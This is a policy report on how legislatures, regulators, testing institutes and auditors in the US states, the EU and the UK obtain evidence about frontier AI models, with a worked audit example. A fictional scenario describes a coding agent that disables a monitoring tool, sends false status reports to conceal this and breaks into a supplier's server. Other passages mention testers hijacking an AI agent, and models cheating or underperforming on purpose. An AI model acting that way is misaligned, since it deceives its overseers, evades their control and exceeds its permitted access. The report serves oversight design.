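New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act (bill S8828; New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can make rules, whereas California's can do so only to recognise equivalent federal requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask for a better incident form. The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to IRMI, an insurance and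 risk publisher. BillTrack50, a bill-tracking site, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. Illinois has a nearly identical rule starting the same day, but companies there must renew their statement every year instead of every two years as in New York.

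The statements do not list models, so they won't show what a company is training. But each state must publish the names of the developers that have filed, so readers can see which companies accept that the law covers them and ask about any that are missing. California has no official list that allows this. One of the named contacts must also receive inquiries about the act from "other governmental entities", and a legislative committee could reasonably claim to be one.

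### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require a yearly independent audit of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final text of SB 53 has no such requirement. Illinois gives auditors two years less to prepare than the California draft would have.

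The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company must hire an outside auditor in which it has no financial interest and give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the company's public documents. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

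The auditor then writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, assess the company's internal controls, and explain what the auditor looked at and how.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents is in the next section, which the audit does not cover. An auditor will still learn something about incidents, because the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to them. But the act does not require the auditor to confirm that the company reported every incident within 72 hours, which would be one of the hardest claims for outsiders to check.

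The company receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. If those officials ask for access, they again receive the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. The General Assembly is not a listed recipient, so its members would have to read the version on the company's website.

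Sources disagree about when the rest of the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date, with the framework and audit requirements following a year later. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 after objections from several parties, including Anthropic. The act applies the 2028 date to the framework and audit but not to incident reports, which supports the law firm's reading. A careful developer would be ready to report incidents from the start of 2027.

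### What the EU's AI Office receives

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a model that is still in training, whereas none of the three states requires a developer to announce a training run.

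Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The act gives little more detail. The rest is in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information.

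A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it also sends a Model Report, in which it must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report is much closer to evidence than a Californian transparency report, because it includes the available reports of outside evaluators and at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to judge whether the test was hard. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

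A company acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. It can release the model without the AI Office's approval, and even before anyone there has read the report.

The code also expects an outside evaluation of every model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similarly safe to another that has already been through the process. The second covers a company that looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could use the second exception often while qualified evaluators are scarce, so the AI Office should ask for proof of the search.

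The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Cybersecurity breaches explicitly include the theft of a model's weights. A signatory should therefore report such a theft to Brussels within five days, even if it injured nobody and the developer could keep it from all three states.

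### The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documents that a provider must keep under the act, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or sends an incorrect or misleading answer. The American laws in the table give no state agency an equivalent power.

Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult a board of representatives of the member states. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and the Commission can ask for access through the interface that customers use or more directly, including through the source code. If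 the results are bad, Article 93 allows the Commission to demand safeguards or have the model restricted or withdrawn.

These powers are discretionary, so officials might never test a given model while it is on the market. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

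It is unclear whether the Commission has used either article since August. Article 91 does not require it to announce a request, and the act requires it to protect the confidential information it obtains, so a lack of published decisions would not prove that it had been idle. It could sensibly start with the Hugging Face attack, by asking for records showing how much the model behind the attack, which OpenAI calls internal, has in common with the models OpenAI sells in Europe.

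### What legislatures receive

California's legislature will get three yearly reports. The Office of Emergency Services will send an anonymised report on incidents. The attorney general must send an anonymised report on whistleblower disclosures, starting on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the law's definitions by the same date.

None of these has to cover the summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 also lists the documents that officials may forward to legislators, which include incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not the summaries. So the statute provides no way for the legislature to receive the documents most likely to warn of trouble early. New York's office may pass both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities".

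New York's yearly report starts on 1 January 2028. It goes to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and to the chair and senior minority member of the two committees that deal with technology. Including minority members is useful because they often cannot compel a company to answer them. Illinois must send its first report to the General Assembly by 1 January 2029. In both states, the report will also recommend changes to the law and include anything else the agency considers relevant to safety.

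States could stop receiving even these reports. All three laws allow a developer to comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead, once the state has recognised that rule as equivalent or stricter. The federal rule need not require developers to send anything to the state. If California recognised such a rule, the Office of Emergency Services might have little left to review and the legislature little left to read. Illinois would recognise a federal rule only if the rule also required independent audits.

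Under the EU AI Act, the European Parliament receives reviews of the law itself, including one due by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers. The Act does not require the Commission to send Model Reports or incident reports to Parliament.

### One developer's year

Larkfield is a fictional company in San Francisco with $2 billion in revenue and customers in New York, Chicago and Paris. It has signed the EU's code. The example is set in 2028, when all the duties above apply. Duties marked "in force" already applied at the end of 2026, and the others are marked with the year they begin.

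In January, Larkfield has its owners and contacts on file in New York and Illinois, as both states will require from 2027. It has published its framework on its website, which California already requires, New York will require from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. It has also given the AI Office an unredacted copy, which the code already requires. Larkfield hires an auditor, which Illinois will require from 2028. It then decides to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has two weeks to tell the Commission, under a rule already in force.

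By the end of March, Larkfield's engineers are using an early version of the model to write software. Larkfield assesses the risks of this and sends two-page summaries to officials in California, New York and Illinois, but no legislators receive them. The requirement to report to California's Office of Emergency Services is already in force. The requirement to report to New York's office starts in 2027, as does the one for the Illinois agency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

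Larkfield releases the model on Tuesday 16 May and publishes a system card the same morning. The card serves as its transparency report in California, where the requirement is in force, and in New York and Illinois, where it applies from 2027. The Illinois date rests on the same dating, and the framework behind the risk summaries is due there only from 2028. The AI Office receives the Model Report, with an outside evaluator's findings and the test samples; this reporting is already in force under the code.

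At nine o'clock on Monday 11 September, an engineer discovers that one of Larkfield's own coding agents has switched off a monitoring tool, sent false status reports to hide this and broken into a supplier's server. The agent runs on the released model. Nobody is hurt. The company's lawyers conclude that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the event counts as a critical safety incident.

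Larkfield now has until nine o'clock on Thursday 14 September to report to New York (effective 2027) and to the agency and attorney general in Illinois (effective 2027, on the same dating). It must also report to the AI Office by Saturday 16 September (in force, under the code) and to California by 26 September (in force). If the agent had interfered with a hospital's equipment and put patients in danger, Larkfield would also have had to warn an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning (in force in California, effective 2027 in New York and Illinois).

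If the lawyers had decided that the deception did not raise the risk enough, Larkfield would not have sent an incident report to any state. It would probably still have owed one to the AI Office, because the code's deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not the model deceived anyone. Failing to report could cost Larkfield up to $1 million in California and up to $60 million in the EU.

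Larkfield sends Brussels updates every four weeks through the autumn. By mid-November it must also update its Model Report, because signatories must do so at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Both requirements are in force under the code. The American agencies may receive nothing more, since amending a report is optional.

The auditor delivers her report on 1 December. She found that in April Larkfield reduced the number of executives who must approve a release, and that it published the change after 45 days instead of 30. By 31 December Larkfield must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the two Illinois offices (2028). The report does not cover whether Larkfield met the 72-hour deadline in September.

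The Illinois agency's first yearly report is due the next day, in 2029. It can mention the September incident but can't name Larkfield. If no other developer had an incident that year, officials would have no other incidents to combine it with and would have to describe it vaguely enough to avoid identifying the company. A legislator could read both that report and Larkfield's audit without learning that they concerned the same company.

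## What do government testing institutes and audit offices see, and what do they pass on?

Unlike the EU, Britain and the American states described above give no public body the right to test a developer's model. The British and American governments still test models, through AISI and CAISI, because the companies agree to it. The two bodies hold some of the best independent evidence about frontier models, but only about the models that companies hand over. National audit offices have strong legal rights to documents, but those rights mostly cover the government's own files.

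### How the institutes obtain models

CAISI relies on memoranda of understanding with each company. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on testing and safeguards. The announcement included no minimum testing time and no penalty for withholding a model. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and that the two older agreements continue in renegotiated form.

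In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that the agreements are voluntary and that CAISI focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. She accepts that its tests may be rigorous but doubts its independence, partly because CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

AISI is in a similar position. The memoranda that the British government published with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 promise cooperation in general terms and are not legally binding. AISI's scope is also narrow. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the technology secretary told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to others, so MPs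 won't learn from AISI whether a model discriminates against some job applicants.

In September 2025, OpenAI described this access in unusually concrete terms. It had given AISI versions of its models with fewer safeguards, unpublished details of how the safeguards worked, and the written reasoning of the AI monitor that looks for biological misuse. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another attack, they could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

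An ordinary customer could not have done much of AISI's work, because the safeguards would have blocked many of the questions and a tester could not easily have told whether the model lacked the knowledge or the filter had caught the request. But this kind of access mostly shows the institutes how a model behaves, not how the company decided whether to release it or what the company's own staff use it for.

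The institutes also cannot act on a bad result. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a release. If AISI considered a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer's view would prevail. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of the voluntary system, along with the fact that AISI is not guaranteed to receive a model or hear about an incident.

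### What the institutes publish

By November 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer by the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra on Parallel Parliament. She added that its findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment. OpenAI's account shows that companies fix flaws the institutes find, but the government has not said how often they do so before a release, or how often they leave flaws unfixed.

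AISI publishes some of its results. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart released joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models to show how fast capabilities are growing. AISI has also written about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government says only that AISI aims to publish "where possible". Without a list of the tests AISI has run, outsiders can't tell whether the published results are typical.

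CAISI has become much less open. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) found that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Congress started asking in August why its reports on models had stopped. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The agency receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

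It is less clear who now directs CAISI's work. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The two accounts are consistent, but nobody has confirmed either on the record. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more money.

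CAISI is also part of a wider federal review that the public knows little about. In June President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before releasing them more broadly. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, although the White House had already asked the company to stagger a release.

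By August, officials were settling the details with the companies. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. The administration then declined to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), and groups on the left and right wrote to ask for it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much access the companies must give or what happens to a model that does badly.

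The White House says participation is voluntary, but this is disputed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two anonymous sources, that the government now approves the lists of organisations that may use the most powerful Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### When a company holds a model back

British MPs identified the weakness of voluntary access early. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to submit new models for testing. In May 2024, the Commons science committee found that the government's testing institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. Rowe recounts in *MPs on AI* that the committee called on the next government to name any developer that refused access and publish the company's reasons.

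The same problem returned on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro called this the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release.

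In a letter published that month, AISI confirmed that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic's reason is still unknown, and the company did not reply to ITPro. AISI's wording suggests that Anthropic was keeping the model inside the US rather than singling out AISI. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two other Anthropic models, so Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another dispute with Washington, but this is a guess. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

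On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an unnamed senior US official defended it as the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company answered ITPro's questions.

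The request probably happened, because an official defended the policy instead of denying it. The companies' response is less clear. According to Kelly's article, Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, and the White House's request does not prove that Anthropic complied.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro on the record that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in early September. That statement and the reported policy could both be true if American agencies test each model first and the company then shares it with Britain before the launch. Britain would still get access, but with less time to test, which could matter a great deal if a company allows only a few weeks for all outside testing. Once a model is on sale, AISI can use it like any other customer, but it can no longer influence the release, and it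 still needs the company's help to test a version without safeguards.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to models beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

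### What reaches Parliament

Ministers choose when to disclose which models AISI has tested. In January 2026, Narayan declined to comment on models under test, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament. Yet the MP who asked already knew that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3.

Ministers said more about AISI once it had impressive access to report. In a May debate, a minister said that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and mentioned Anthropic's Mythos. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. Westminster Brief records both statements. The government later also named GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

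There can be good reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, since its existence may be valuable news to competitors, but they are much weaker once the model is public. A month after every major release, the government could publish whether AISI had the model beforehand, for how many days, and with which safeguards removed. MPs would then learn about another case like Mythos 5.1 from a minister instead of a newspaper. The science committee's 2024 proposal would have had a similar effect.

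Parliament has also had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. The Business and Trade Committee wanted its long-delayed meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. When AISI replied in early September, it offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs are away. Byrne complained to de Zoete in a letter on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a sitting week and an answer by 15 September, and copied the letter to Narayan. AISI gave evidence in public on 13 October, after the companies had given theirs. The delay may have been only poor scheduling, but the committee had no faster way to get AISI's view of the models.

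On 29 November, de Zoete and his co-director, Nate Burnikell, sent AISI's view directly to the Prime Minister, rather than through a committee, in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked AISI to publish it that afternoon, so MPs could compare the passages he had quoted with the full text within hours.

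The directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "no reliable evidence" shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors said they believed the warning about human control that Burnham read out, but remained "highly uncertain".

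MPs should take these judgements seriously because they come from people who have tested more frontier models than almost anyone outside the companies. But the quoted passages are forecasts, which a reader can't check the way she could check a test result. To examine the warning, a committee could ask AISI which tests changed its directors' minds, which developers' models those tests covered, and what the companies said when they saw the results. Some of the answers might have to be confidential.

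The letter also reached the public because the Prime Minister wanted it to. He was about to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter supported his case. A letter that embarrassed the government might have stayed private.

### What national audit offices can do

Most legislatures can turn to a national audit office as well as to ministers. The office checks how public bodies spend money and do their jobs, and its auditors have a legal right to see internal documents. That right covers bodies that exercise public authority or spend public money, but frontier developers run mostly on private money.

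| Audit office | Main law | Access to public bodies | Access to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Audit Office (NAO) | National Audit Act 1983, sections 6 and 8 | Documents that the body under examination holds or controls, with explanations | Some records about public money, for example from contractors and grant recipients |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Title 31 of the US Code, sections 716 and 717 | Records of federal agencies, with a right to sue for them | Records that another law or an agreement already entitles it to see, such as some contract records |
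| European Court of Auditors | Article 287 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | Documents and on-the-spot checks at EU institutions and bodies | Documents and on-the-spot checks at organisations that receive EU money |

AISI is part of a government department, so the NAO can examine how economically, efficiently and effectively it uses its resources. The NAO's auditors could read AISI's agreements with developers, requests for models, test reports and emails. They could also read company material that AISI keeps, such as a log OpenAI had sent it. But the 1983 act would give the NAO no right to a log that OpenAI only showed AISI's staff on a screen in San Francisco.

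An NAO report could answer the questions that ministers have dodged. For every model since 2023, auditors could record when AISI asked for it, when it arrived, how long testing lasted, what AISI told the company and whether anything changed. They could publish totals without naming models. The Public Accounts Committee could then question the department's most senior official about the results. The act stops the NAO from questioning the merits of a policy objective. The NAO could therefore report, for example, that voluntary access had failed in six of 40 cases, but Parliament would have to decide whether to make access compulsory.

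GAO has a similar role and more explicit enforcement powers. A congressional committee can ask it to examine CAISI, and GAO's own rules give the same priority to requests from a committee's senior minority member. This would particularly help members who cannot issue a subpoena. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, so CAISI could not easily refuse a request by citing trade secrets.

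If an agency still refuses, GAO can go to court. It cannot sue over certain intelligence records, or if the president or his budget director certifies that a record falls into a protected category and that disclosing it would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has also struggled to get records from the White House. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the head of GAO lacked standing to bring it. If the anonymous accounts of CAISI's move are right, evidence about American testing may be moving to the part of government where GAO has the most difficulty getting it.

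GAO can issue subpoenas to private companies, but only for records that another law or agreement already entitles it to see. A federal contract with OpenAI might give GAO access to the records of that contract, but it would not give GAO access to the company's safety tests of a commercial model.

The European Court of Auditors can examine the AI Office because the office is part of the Commission. It could ask how many Model Reports officials had read, how long they took, and whether they had used their powers to demand documents or test a model. A developer that received an EU research grant would have to account to the court only for the grant.

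The court might be refused documents it asks for, as it was when it examined the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks. The two institutions did not agree on how to share such information until 2019. The central bank could point to special limits on the court's mandate over it, which do not apply to the Commission. Still, an AI Office that holds a lot of confidential company material might be tempted to make a similar argument.

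Auditors have published several reports on AI, but none of the best-known ones assesses how well a government tests frontier models. The NAO's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed 87 public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI. That year, the European Court of Auditors criticised how the Commission coordinated AI investment. GAO described how companies build and test generative AI, drawing on published documents and voluntary interviews with the companies.

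The NAO's 2023 report on Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is a closer model. The auditors examined whether Ofcom was ready to enforce new online safety rules, without inspecting the social media companies. They could examine AISI in the same way. In the Mythos 5.1 case, they could establish what AISI asked for and what Anthropic replied, but they would have no more right than AISI to see the model.

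## What does an auditor examine, and how much access does a sound conclusion need?

National audit offices cannot inspect a developer's files, so private auditors and evaluators do most of that work, with the company's permission. The conclusions they can properly draw depend on the question they are answering and how much they see.

### Four different jobs

People use the word "audit" loosely for four jobs. The first is model evaluation, in which an evaluator sets tasks and scores the results. This shows how one version of the model behaved on those tasks with the tools it had. Even a perfect evaluation would not show whether the company followed its own rules when it released the model.

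Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, define a compliance review as an outsider's check on whether a company keeps to its safety framework. They distinguish it from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's way of applying it are good enough to control the risks. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

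In a security audit, the auditor checks who can copy a model's weights or switch off its monitoring, and may have specialists try to break in. Security auditing is older than frontier AI and has many more practitioners. Anthropic holds an outside certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but the certificate isn't evidence of what the company's models can do.

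An incident investigation works backwards from something that went wrong. According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks an investigation should cover which models took part, which safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people, which training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

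### One audit, step by step

Larkfield, the fictional developer, is due for its Illinois audit, and its auditor starts with the scope. The law sets the minimum, and her contract lists the models and period it covers, along with anything she will leave out and why. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope partway through, because a company can technically keep its promises while defeating their purpose if auditors can't look beyond a short list.

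Next, the auditor needs criteria. Larkfield's framework promises to keep the company's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) accurate after release. That promise is too vague for a clear pass or fail. Homewood and colleagues offer three ways to handle it. She could grade the promise as it stands, which takes little work but leaves a lot to her own interpretation. She could score the maturity of the company's process on a five-step scale. Or she could translate the promise into controls, specific measures that either exist or don't. Their sample controls for this promise include two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. She chooses controls because each one should leave a record, though a company could satisfy all of them even if its two monitors never read anything.

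Again following Homewood and colleagues, she requests four kinds of evidence: structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes; procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails; operational information, from interviews and from watching people work; and technical information, such as test results, system logs and the model itself. Such requests tend to lead to further ones. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen follow-up questions. If Larkfield refuses her something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say she should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as standards for financial auditors already provide.

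She cannot check everything, so she samples. Suppose Larkfield updated its models 60 times during the year and skipped the required sign-off for five of them. If she checks ten updates at random, she has a 39% chance of missing all five. If she checks 25, the chance falls to 6%. She should draw the sample from the deployment system's own records, not from a list Larkfield prepared, because she cannot sample an update that the list omits.

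The sample leads her to the release on 16 May, which two executives approved, although the framework on Larkfield's website that day required three. Internal records show that the company changed the rule on 10 April but did not publish the change until 25 May, nine days after the release. Meanwhile, her technical team repeats some of Larkfield's safety tests and confirms that the model it received is the one customers use.

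The law requires the auditor to report the reason for a deviation, so she interviews the people involved. Homewood and colleagues list reasons staff might withhold information, including fear of retaliation, pay that rises with the company's value, and confidentiality agreements. She therefore chooses whom to interview and meets them alone. An engineer tells her that the third executive had often been slow to sign.

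Larkfield then sees a draft and may correct errors and add evidence. It objects that the 30 days allowed for publishing a change should run from a board meeting in late April. The auditor disagrees, keeps the finding and prints the objection beside it so that readers can judge. She concludes that Larkfield substantially complied, with one material deviation. She also states what she left out, how confident she is, how she reached her view and what Larkfield should change.

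An audit needs a follow-up because its conclusions go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse once the model, its safeguards or the way customers access it has materially changed. Homewood and colleagues discuss three approaches to a company that fails a review. Under the least demanding, the company delays nothing. Under the two stricter ones, it delays certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas. In practice, reviewers have followed up by reviewing again. METR (2026) assessed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report, then the revised version it received on 3 March, and listed the differences between its two reviews.

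### What each kind of access can support

An auditor needs different access for different claims.

| What the auditor gets | Claims it can support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Customers cannot easily get a given kind of help from it today | Whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed and, by comparison, how much they add | Whether the tester drew out everything the model can do |
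| Internal model data, such as its written reasoning, its weights and the numbers it computes on the way to an answer | Whether the model seems to recognise tests or to underperform on purpose | Behaviour that leaves no trace the auditor knows how to read |
| Unredacted documents | What the company decided, when and on what evidence | Tests and discussions that nobody put in the file |
| Logs | Which tests the company ran, what its agents did and who used a model | Gaps in the logs, and tampering |
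| Staff | How the rules work in practice, and where to look next | Anything that people are afraid to say |

An auditor needs access suited to the question, and more access of another kind is no substitute. To tell whether a company followed its framework, an auditor needs internal documents, even if they already have the model's weights. But even a complete set of documents would not show whether the company's filters work.

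Two additional sources of information helped METR evaluate GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system read the model's written reasoning. This exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that would undermine the results if they were false. The answers raised METR's confidence, but METR relied on OpenAI's word that they were true.

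### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four levels, so that a reader can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
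| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Extensive documents, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews, and removal of all safeguards | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
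| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected the second to be practical by mid-2026 and thought the third might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

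For a legislature, the step from the first level to the second probably matters most. At the first level, an auditor takes most of what the company tells her at face value. At the second, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, although she still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her. The extra cost is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Homewood and colleagues propose three packages for a company's compliance review. In the minimalist package, a big accounting firm reads high-level documents at a time the company chooses and grades the framework as it stands, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the middle package, an accounting firm and an evaluation firm conduct the review together every 12 months. They read internal documents and interview staff, and the company publishes the overall result. The comprehensive package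 adds logs, technical tests and a full set of controls, and the company publishes a summary report.

Accounting firms are paired with evaluation firms such as METR because accountants know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms have the opposite strengths. The minimalist package would give outsiders hardly anything to check. Even the comprehensive package, with one review a year, is slow for companies that release several models a year. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews for things that change slowly (such as governance), an extra review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring for the rest.

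### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and its safeguards block every one. The safeguards may still fail sometimes, and a short calculation shows how often they could fail and still pass this test.

Call the true failure rate p. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times, or (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would happen only 5% of the time:

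(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs less than one time in 20. When no run fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If one of the 300 runs had failed, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

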